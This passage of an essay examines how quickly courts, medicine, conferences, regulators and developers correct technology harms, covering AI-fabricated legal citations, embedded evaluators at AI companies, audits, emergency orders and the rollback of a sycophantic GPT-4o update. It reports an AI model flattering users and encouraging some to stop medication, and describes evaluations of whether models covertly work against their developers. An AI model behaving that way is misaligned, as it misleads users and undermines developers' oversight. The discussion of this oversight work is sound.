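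If the decline is real, the profession may have had little to do with it. Charlotin mainly credits better AI models and tools. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested eight models that had each powered the free version of ChatGPT, using 92 requests for legal documents. About 25% of the citations from early models were invented or attached the wrong name to a real case. That figure fell to 1.2% in mid-2024, then rose to 6.6% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. If errors are independent, a brief with 20 citations would have a 22% chance of containing at least one such error at the 1.2% rate and a 74% chance at the 6.6% rate. The tests ended before the count began to fall, so they do not rule out Charlotin's explanation, but they show that newer models do not always make fewer citation errors.

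The errors may also be getting harder to spot. According to *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026), the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit observed in February 2026 that the problem now often involves false quotations or statements of law. A search can reveal that a case doesn't exist, but someone has to read a real case to discover that it doesn't support the argument.

Software is only a partial help. The best system that Liu and colleagues tested found 84% of the errors they had planted in legal excerpts, but judging by its reported scores, roughly six in ten of its warnings were false alarms. It caught only about half of the wrong page references.

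### Larger penalties, but fewer of them

Charlotin told OPB in April that penalties were rising. A federal court had just ordered an Oregon lawyer to pay $109,700. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York judge ended a case because of a lawyer's false citations and later ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had exposed him. Langham describes a continuing crackdown.

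By her figures, though, the typical case now seems less likely to lead to a penalty. Courts imposed a payment in 19% of US cases in 2025 and 9% in the first seven months of 2026. Referrals for discipline fell from 11% to 3%. About 60% of cases in both years came from people without lawyers, so a change in who was caught doesn't explain the drop. Some of the 2026 cases may yet lead to penalties, and judges may be treating minor errors more leniently now that they see so many.

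Judges also disagree about how to respond to such errors. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes a Seventh Circuit appeal in which a dissenting judge wanted sanctions for an "astonishing number" of false citations, but the majority only reminded the lawyer to take care. Lawyers who expect a reminder have less reason to check their citations than lawyers who expect to lose their licences.

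Professional discipline cannot reach the largest group, people who represent themselves. They have no licence to lose and no compulsory training, and many cannot afford the databases that would reveal a false case. Better models help them, but another ethics opinion would not. *Pro Se Automation*, a study of about 4.6 million federal civil cases brought by people outside prison, found that the share filed without a lawyer rose from a long-run level of about 11% to 16.8% in fiscal year 2025.

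### Where the 17 years come from

Medicine has a reputation for changing much more slowly. Writers often say that research takes 17 years to reach patients, a figure from Andrew Balas and Suzanne Boren's *Managing Clinical Knowledge for Health Care Improvement* (2000).

Balas and Boren took nine procedures, including flu vaccination, mammograms and eye examinations for people with diabetes. They compared how widely doctors used each one with the number of years since a landmark study had supported it. Use had grown by an average of 3.2 percentage points a year. At that pace, a procedure would reach half of eligible patients in:

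**50 / 3.2 ≈ 15.6 years**

Adding about 1.4 years for journals to accept, print and index the research gives 17.

The 50% threshold is arbitrary. A 25% threshold would give a total of about 9 years, and an 80% threshold about 26. The method also assumes that use grows in a straight line, while new practices usually spread slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. Nine procedures are a small sample, and several were well known for being underused. *The Answer Is 17 Years, What Is the Question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) points out that other studies also arrived at 17 years but measured between different points. Their agreement is therefore partly a coincidence.

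The estimate has a more basic weakness as a guide to correction, because it measures how long doctors take to adopt useful practices rather than to abandon harmful ones, which can happen faster. In July 2002, a large US trial found that a common hormone treatment for menopause raised the risk of breast cancer, heart disease and stroke. American prescriptions for hormone therapy had been about 90 million a year, and Hersh, Stefanick and Stafford (2004) projected 57 million for 2003.

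### The anaesthesia standards

Anaesthetists changed their practice faster than the 17-year figure suggests. In 1978 Jeffrey Cooper and colleagues published a study of mishaps and near misses in anaesthesia, most of which involved human error. A patient whose breathing tube came loose could suffer brain damage within minutes if nobody noticed.

In 1985 Harvard's nine teaching hospitals adopted compulsory minimum standards for anaesthesia, after costly claims worried their malpractice insurer. An anaesthetist had to stay in the room throughout, check blood pressure and heart rate at least every five minutes, and use an alarm that sounded if the breathing circuit disconnected. The American Society of Anesthesiologists adopted national standards in October 1986. From 1990 its standards also included pulse oximeters, which measure oxygen in the blood through a clip on the finger.

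The Harvard standards came seven years after Cooper's study, but the national rule followed less than two years later. Compliance was comparatively easy because a hospital could buy the monitors once and use them in every operation. An alarm also works when the anaesthetist is too tired or distracted to follow a written reminder.

The results are encouraging but less conclusive than is often assumed. Among fairly healthy patients at the Harvard hospitals, John Eichhorn (1989) counted 10 serious accidents caused by anaesthesia in 757,000 operations before the standards and one in 244,000 afterwards. If the risk had not changed, a split at least this favourable would occur about one time in five. Anaesthesia became much safer over the following decades, but drugs, training and equipment also improved.

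### Guidance on clinical AI

Rules for AI in medicine so far look more like Opinion 512 than the anaesthesia standards. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI published voluntary guidance. They asked hospitals to test AI tools for risk and bias, monitor them after installation, train staff and report safety problems confidentially.

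Paige Nong and colleagues (2025) analysed a 2023 survey and found that 61% of US hospitals using predictive models had checked the models' accuracy on local patients, and 44% had checked them for bias. Such checks could have exposed the weaknesses of Epic's sepsis tool before doctors relied on it. The survey predates the guidance, so these figures are a baseline and don't measure its effect.

In April 2025, NHS England issued guidance on AI tools that listen to consultations and write the notes. In June, according to Sky News, its national chief clinical information officer warned that products failing to meet NHS requirements were still in wide use. Two months is too short to judge compliance, but the warning shows that doctors had adopted the tools before the rules were in place.

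### A conference changes its rules

Peer review depends on unpaid referees who, unlike opposing lawyers, usually gain nothing from finding an error. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 references from 2025 alone were invented. Moderators of preprint sites and journals caught only a fraction of them.

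A profession can rewrite its rules quickly when it controls entry, as STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, did between its 2026 and 2027 editions. For 2026, it offered authors feedback from an AI tool before they submitted, according to STOC's *Experimental Program*. The programme committee then wrote in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* that AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. For 2027, it limited each author to five submissions, made the submissions public under the authors' names, and required a video in which an author explains the work.

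STOC didn't need a legislature or court to adopt its rules, and it can enforce them at once by rejecting any paper submitted without a video. But its public list showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, compared with about 800 in earlier years. The limit of five papers per author doesn't prevent an increase when many people each submit one more. The higher count doesn't show that the rules failed, because there might have been even more submissions without them, and the videos are meant to test understanding rather than reduce numbers. Still, referees now have about twice as many papers to judge, as well as the videos.

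### Should AI engineers need a licence?

The engineers who build AI generally do not answer to a professional body, as the lawyers and doctors who use it do. *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (Sharma, 2025) proposes making AI engineering a profession like law or medicine. Anyone building commercial AI products would need a licence, standardised training and proof of competence. Engineers would write binding technical and ethical standards for each field, and those who failed to meet the standards could lose their livelihood.

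Sharma's main example is the COVID-19 pandemic, when developers produced hundreds of AI tools for diagnosis and care within months, some in four weeks. Reviewers later found basic errors in how developers trained or tested the tools and judged none ready for patients, but hospitals were already using some. She argues that governments lack the agility and expertise to prevent this alone, and that lawsuits against technology companies have had little success. She therefore prefers control before release. In the formula for accumulated harm, licensing would lower the rate of harm, h, instead of shortening the delay, L.

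A licence could also give engineers a reason to resist their employers. If the dosing app needed a licensed engineer's approval, an engineer who thought of testing it with pounds could refuse to sign until someone had run that test, and the company could not replace her with an unlicensed colleague.

The experience of law suggests that licensing would not be enough. Every lawyer in Charlotin's database had trained and been admitted, and could lose the right to practise, yet many did not check whether the cases they cited existed. Licensing lawyers also does not cover people who represent themselves. Sharma's licence would leave a similar gap in AI, because it covers commercial products and would miss somebody who downloads a model and gives away an app built on it.

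Creating the profession could take a long time. Wyoming began licensing engineers in 1907, and the last of the 48 states followed about 40 years later. Voluntary licensing has failed in software. American licensing boards introduced a professional examination for software engineers in 2013 and dropped it in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it. Few employers required the licence. Sharma's proposal would avoid that problem by making licences compulsory, but legislators would have to act first.

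It is also unclear whom to license. Hundreds of people may work on one model, and Amodei writes that AI already produces most of the code at major AI companies. Licensing the person who approves a product's release would be more practical, starting with uses such as medicine where mistakes are most dangerous. A board could examine a few thousand such people much sooner than every programmer.

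## Can correction be made faster?

People who hold the third view argue that the length of a delay depends on the design of the correction process. If they are right, there are options besides accepting the harm or keeping the product off the market. In the dosing example, correction takes a year and 216 children suffer an overdose. Suppose a central reporting office cut the detection delay from five months to two, and a regulator with the power to issue temporary orders cut the decision delay from six months to three. Correction would then take six months, and 72 children would suffer an overdose. That would prevent two thirds of the harm without delaying the app's release.

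Institutions that do similar work differ in speed. A civil case takes about four times as long to reach trial in Washington, DC, as in southern Florida. OSHA has finished standards in roughly half the time when Congress or a court set a deadline. Enow calls the choice between speed and democracy a "false binary". She suggests that legislatures set broad limits and let standing expert bodies make quick technical decisions within them, subject to audit and review. Whether such reforms would work for AI depends on which stage of correction they are meant to shorten.

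### Outside evaluators inside AI companies

Until recently, outside testers usually saw a model shortly before its release. In June 2026, for example, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement and needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team for what it published.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model is too late. The problem behind the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development, so tests of the finished model could not have caught it. A model may also do damage while a company is using it internally, and whether anyone notices depends on the company's monitoring as much as on the model. An embedded evaluator, who works inside the company but is employed by another organisation, might see such a problem months before the public could.

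Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the aim as closing the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own.

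The first results came quickly. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and finished on 29 October, and METR published its report a week later.

Inside access revealed that Anthropic was less sure in private than in public about how much AI was speeding up its research. In August, it had told the public that AI was speeding up the work, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, but it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators.

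But outsiders cannot check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. When a committee of British MPs asked Anthropic about the redactions, White (2026) replied for the company, refusing to supply the missing information because it could help other developers move faster, and accepting that this makes METR's work hard to verify.

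OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, with four assessors. The table draws on the assessors' announcements and on the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

| Assessor | What it will examine | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would catch them | Six people for four months |
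| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | First of two planned assessments |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception and manipulation | Six weeks, unpaid |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

In September, OpenAI's Sam Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its own access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI decides what Transluce's staff may see and must approve the people Transluce sends. Critics told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal messages, and that Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee not on an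 approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Transluce is also not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. By Apollo's argument, embedding matters most for those models. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings, but the public will not.

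Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because METR has too few staff and close social ties to people at AI companies, and because Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR discloses the social ties itself, and it took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment. The lack of authority is the more serious objection, because a bank supervisor's employer can order the bank to change, whereas METR can only publish. Embedding evaluators may therefore shorten the detection delay but not the decision delay.

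It also covers a narrow set of harms. These evaluators mostly study how models behave in training and inside the company. They are unlikely to hear about a child given the wrong dose or an applicant rejected by biased software.

### Audits by law and by agreement

Illinois has gone further than California and New York by requiring large developers of the most advanced models to hire an independent auditor every year. The governor signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. The audits begin in January 2028, a year after the rest of the law takes effect, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from trusting companies' own reports to verifying them.

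The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed with President Trump in September 2026, should produce auditors much sooner than the Illinois law, whose audits start almost 18 months after the governor signed it. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies will hire auditors by 31 December, about three months after signing. But the Accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), so a company could drop its auditor without breaking the law.

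The companies also plan to agree on standards for their internal controls only in January, after they have hired the auditors. Without a standard, an auditor has to decide what counts as passing while being paid by a company that wants to pass. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit if the government required accreditation, but there is precedent for her concern. Arthur Andersen approved the energy company Enron's misleading accounts while earning large fees from it, and after Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress created a board to inspect auditors.

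Annual audits are a slow way to detect a new fault. If a fault is equally likely to appear on any day of the year, the next audit will be six months away on average. In the dosing example, the number of users would double in that time. Audits are better suited to checking whether a company has a working system for detecting faults itself. An auditor could ask, for instance, how many complaints about wrong doses the company received and how long it took an engineer to read each one. The Illinois law would not require such an audit of the dosing app, however, because the law concerns catastrophic risks from the largest developers.

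### Soft law

Gary Marchant, who helped popularise the pacing problem, thinks governments should rely more on soft law, meaning guidelines, codes of conduct, private standards and other measures that courts can't directly enforce. His argument in Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021) is mainly practical. About 15 years earlier, he had been in discussions where some people insisted that only binding law could govern nanotechnology, but when he wrote, the United States still had no law specifically about it.

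Soft law can be effective if others enforce it. Leading journals publish stem cell research only if the researchers follow agreed standards, so a scientist who ignores them damages her career. Courts can treat an established industry standard as evidence of what a careful company would do, and insurers can refuse to cover companies that ignore it. In the case of the dosing app, app stores could agree within weeks to list only medical apps whose makers have tested them with both pounds and kilograms.

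Most soft law has no such backing. Marchant and Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez collected 634 AI programmes and found that about two thirds had no public mechanism for ensuring that they delivered what they promised. Those programmes may still have worked, since a company may keep a promise that nobody checks, but outsiders would struggle to tell. Marchant also concedes that AI companies have less reason to follow guidelines that reduce their profits, such as a rule against manipulating users. Currie, Schlagwein and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking technology regulation in the age of AI risks*, add that professional associations can usually do no more than expel a member or damage its reputation. Soft law therefore looks most useful as a first step, for harms that companies would like to avoid anyway, while legislators work on the rest.

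### Temporary rules and emergency orders

Legislators can also act quickly if they promise to reconsider. The British government introduced the Coronavirus Act on 19 March 2020, and it became law six days later. Most of its powers expired after two years, and the House of Commons had to vote every six months on whether to keep the temporary ones. This made it easier for MPs to accept a law they had barely had time to read. But the first six-monthly debate lasted only 90 minutes, and MPs could only accept or reject the temporary powers as a whole.

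A sunset clause, which ends a law on a fixed date unless legislators renew it, can also remove a useful protection by accident. The US programme that required high-risk chemical plants to guard against terrorist attacks lost its legal authority in July 2023 because Congress failed to renew it in time. A review clause avoids this risk because the law stays in force while officials reconsider it. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission must consider every year whether to change the list of high-risk uses, and it can add some uses without a new law. Those uses must fall within areas the Act already covers, such as hiring, so the Commission could add a new kind of hiring tool but not a use in an area that legislators didn't foresee.

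An emergency order is faster still. On 20 March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT exposed some users' conversation titles and payment details. Ten days later, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked the service in Italy. OpenAI restored access on 28 April, after giving users more information and a way to object to the use of their data. The authority's ordinary investigation ended with a fine in December 2024, about 20 months after the emergency order had secured these changes.

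The order also affected people who had suffered no harm. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that the output of Italian programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub fell by about half in the first two working days of the block. It then recovered, and more Italians started using tools that bypass such blocks. An emergency order can therefore lose some of its effect within days, although OpenAI still had a reason to comply if it wanted its Italian customers back.

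### Officials and judges who use AI

If paperwork slows institutions down, AI might help them get through it faster. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) gives the example of the US limit on fine soot in the air. The EPA took three years to change that one number and had to process 700,000 public comments.

In 2025 the British government reported that a tool called Consult had sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry into themes in about two hours, at a cost of £240. Experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. At the same rate, 700,000 comments would take 28 hours to sort and about 308 hours to check, and the checking would be about eight weeks' work for one person.

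Twenty-two hours of checking for 50,000 responses is about 1.6 seconds each, so the experts can't have read them all. Checking this light may be enough to learn what most people think, but a rule can fail in court because officials ignored one important objection, and a list of common themes can easily leave out an unusual technical comment.

As with OSHA's standards, more than half of the time the EPA took to reconsider its soot limit passed before there were any public comments on the proposal to sort. The agency announced the reconsideration in June 2021 but did not publish a proposal until January 2023. To save most of that time, AI would have to help officials gather and analyse evidence, and a chatbot cannot take physical measurements such as dust levels in a workplace.

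AI has also saved time in trials on individual cases, but it has made errors. The UK Home Office tested a tool that summarised interviews with asylum seekers. In the 2025 evaluation, the tool saved caseworkers 23 minutes per case, but 9% of the summaries were inaccurate or lacked references to the interview transcript. The Home Office removed those summaries from the pilot. Over 1,000 cases, that would be about 380 hours saved and around 90 faulty summaries. Most of the saving would disappear if caseworkers had to read every transcript in full to find the faulty summaries, but without any checks, an applicant could lose a valid claim because the summary left out a threat against her.

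An FDA scientist said in 2025 that an AI pilot had let him do drug review work in minutes instead of three days. But two months later, FDA employees told CNN that the agency's AI assistant, Elsa, sometimes cited studies that did not exist.

Judges have made the same mistake as the lawyers they punish. In July 2025, two US federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, each withdrew a ruling that contained errors such as false quotations. They later said that an intern had used ChatGPT in one case and a law clerk had used Perplexity in the other. Lawyers pointed out the errors within days in Wingate's case and after about three weeks in Neals's. An asylum seeker without a lawyer would be much less likely to notice such errors.

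Caputo wants agencies to keep a file on each AI system they use, recording its purpose, test results and versions. If an update would in effect change the rule the system applies, the agency would have to go through a new public procedure. Courts would defer to agencies that had audited their systems properly. US agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, 445 of them "high-impact", so some safeguard of this kind is needed. Nobody has tested Caputo's proposal, and it would add work at first, although an agency could reuse one audit across many decisions.

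AI also helps the people who send documents to institutions. American courts already receive more complaints drafted with AI, and STOC's referees have about twice as many papers to judge. If an agency uses AI to handle each comment in half the time, but the public uses AI to send three times as many, the agency's workload rises by 50%. Even crude automation can flood a consultation. New York's attorney general found that about 18 million of the more than 22 million comments on the Federal Communications Commission's 2017 proposal to repeal net neutrality rules were fake, including 7.7 million from one college student. Tools that group similar comments would help with copies like those, but they would help less with AI-written comments that all make different points.

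### Repair by the developer

The fastest corrections have come from developers that run their own products. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter users and agree with them too readily. Users posted examples of it praising absurd business plans or encouraging people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on 27 April, began restoring the previous version the next day and had nearly finished by 29 April, without any regulator or court taking part.

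OpenAI could act this quickly because it had kept the old version and ran the model on its own servers. It did not have to find the cause first. The company later suggested that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened an older signal that limited sycophancy. Restoring last month's version of the dosing app would stop the overdoses on the day of the nurse's call, if that version had handled pounds correctly. A regulator could require the maker of every medical app to keep a previous version ready to restore.

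The company's account also shows why such repairs are unreliable. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because its measurements looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like it. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. Many users liked the behaviour that harmed some others, so the company had little commercial reason to look for it until it became embarrassing.

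Less conspicuous problems lasted much longer. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations, and introduced parental controls in September, after the Raines sued. The version of GPT-4o that it restored in April is central to the lawsuits over suicides, and many users later objected to losing it. A developer's repair is therefore good evidence of how fast correction can be once the developer wants to fix a problem. Regulators and courts are still needed for harms that are profitable or hidden, or that fall on people who are not customers.

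#### When a fix starts a race

Developers cannot repair software as quickly when other people run it. On 21 October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found the flaws with the help of OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web. The operator of each of those websites then had to install the fixes.

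Publishing a fix can temporarily increase the danger, because attackers can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. AI may help them do this faster. In 2017 the WannaCry malware hit hospitals and companies that had not installed a fix Microsoft had released 59 days earlier. In the PHP case, news of the flaws leaked early, and the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget. SC Media UK reported that by 26 October attackers had broken into servers that a researcher had left vulnerable as decoys, but nobody had reported mass exploitation.

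This was a good result, though five days is too short to judge it. AI shortened the detection delay by finding the flaws, and volunteers and companies quickly wrote the fixes. The implementation delay still depended on a great many website operators, some of whom may not know that their site uses PHP.

### Adaptation buffers

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, proposed in 2025 that governments should plan around what she calls adaptation buffers, the periods between an AI capability's first appearance and its wide availability. The first model with a dangerous ability is usually expensive to build, and only a few companies have one. Costs then fall, and eventually someone releases a similar model that anyone can download. Toner thinks that trying to prevent this spread indefinitely would fail and would require intrusive controls, so society should use the buffer to prepare.

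In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download, were six to seven months behind the best models in cybersecurity. The table compares this lag with how long some of the responses above took.

| Response | Time taken | Fits within the buffer? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI starts restoring the old GPT-4o | 3 days after release | Yes |
| Italy's order on ChatGPT | 10 days after the leak | Yes |
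| Hiring auditors under the White House Accord | About 3 months after signing, if on time | Yes |
| EU ban on "nudification" apps | About 11 months after the images began to spread | No |
| Start of audits under Illinois's SB 315 | Almost 18 months after signing | No |
| An average OSHA standard | 93 months | No |

A buffer of this length is long enough for patches, emergency orders and voluntary agreements, but work on new legislation would have to begin before the capability appeared. The comparison also makes institutions look faster than they are, because several of the times in the table leave out earlier stages. The 18 months for Illinois, for example, exclude the time legislators spent on the bill.

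The buffer also starts when a capability first appears, which may be inside a company. If defenders learn of it two months later, they have four or five months left rather than six or seven. This is one of the better arguments for embedded evaluators, because defenders could lose less time if evaluators were free to warn the makers of important software about a new model's hacking ability at once. A rule that forbids evaluators to publish results on internal models makes this harder, unless the company issues the warning itself.

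Toner's idea applies best to deliberate misuse, where the danger grows as more people get the capability. It gives no protection against an accident involving the first model with that capability, such as the botnet that Amodei fears. It also does little about harms like biased hiring, where the time available depends on how soon employers adopt the software. Institutions may have several years to correct those harms, if they can obtain the data.

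### Quick orders need quick appeals

Faster decisions will include more mistakes, and mistakes can cause harm too. Suppose a sound dosing app prevents 20 overdoses a month that parents would otherwise cause by mistake, and a wrongly withdrawn app takes four months to return to the market. Each mistaken order then leads to 80 more overdoses. An order that stops a dangerous app after six months instead of twelve prevents 144. Even if the slower procedure never made mistakes, quick orders would reduce the total harm if more than 36% of them concerned dangerous apps. If an appeal could restore a sound app within one month, that threshold would fall to about 12%.

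Regulators could therefore justify acting on weaker evidence if they also corrected their own mistakes quickly. One way is to hold the hearing within two weeks after the order rather than before it. The company could still reply, and children would not be using the app in the meantime. The regulator would have to show its evidence, though, which the US government has not done for its June order against Anthropic's models. A small company might not survive even two weeks without sales, so a fair system would also compensate companies for orders that turned out unjustified.
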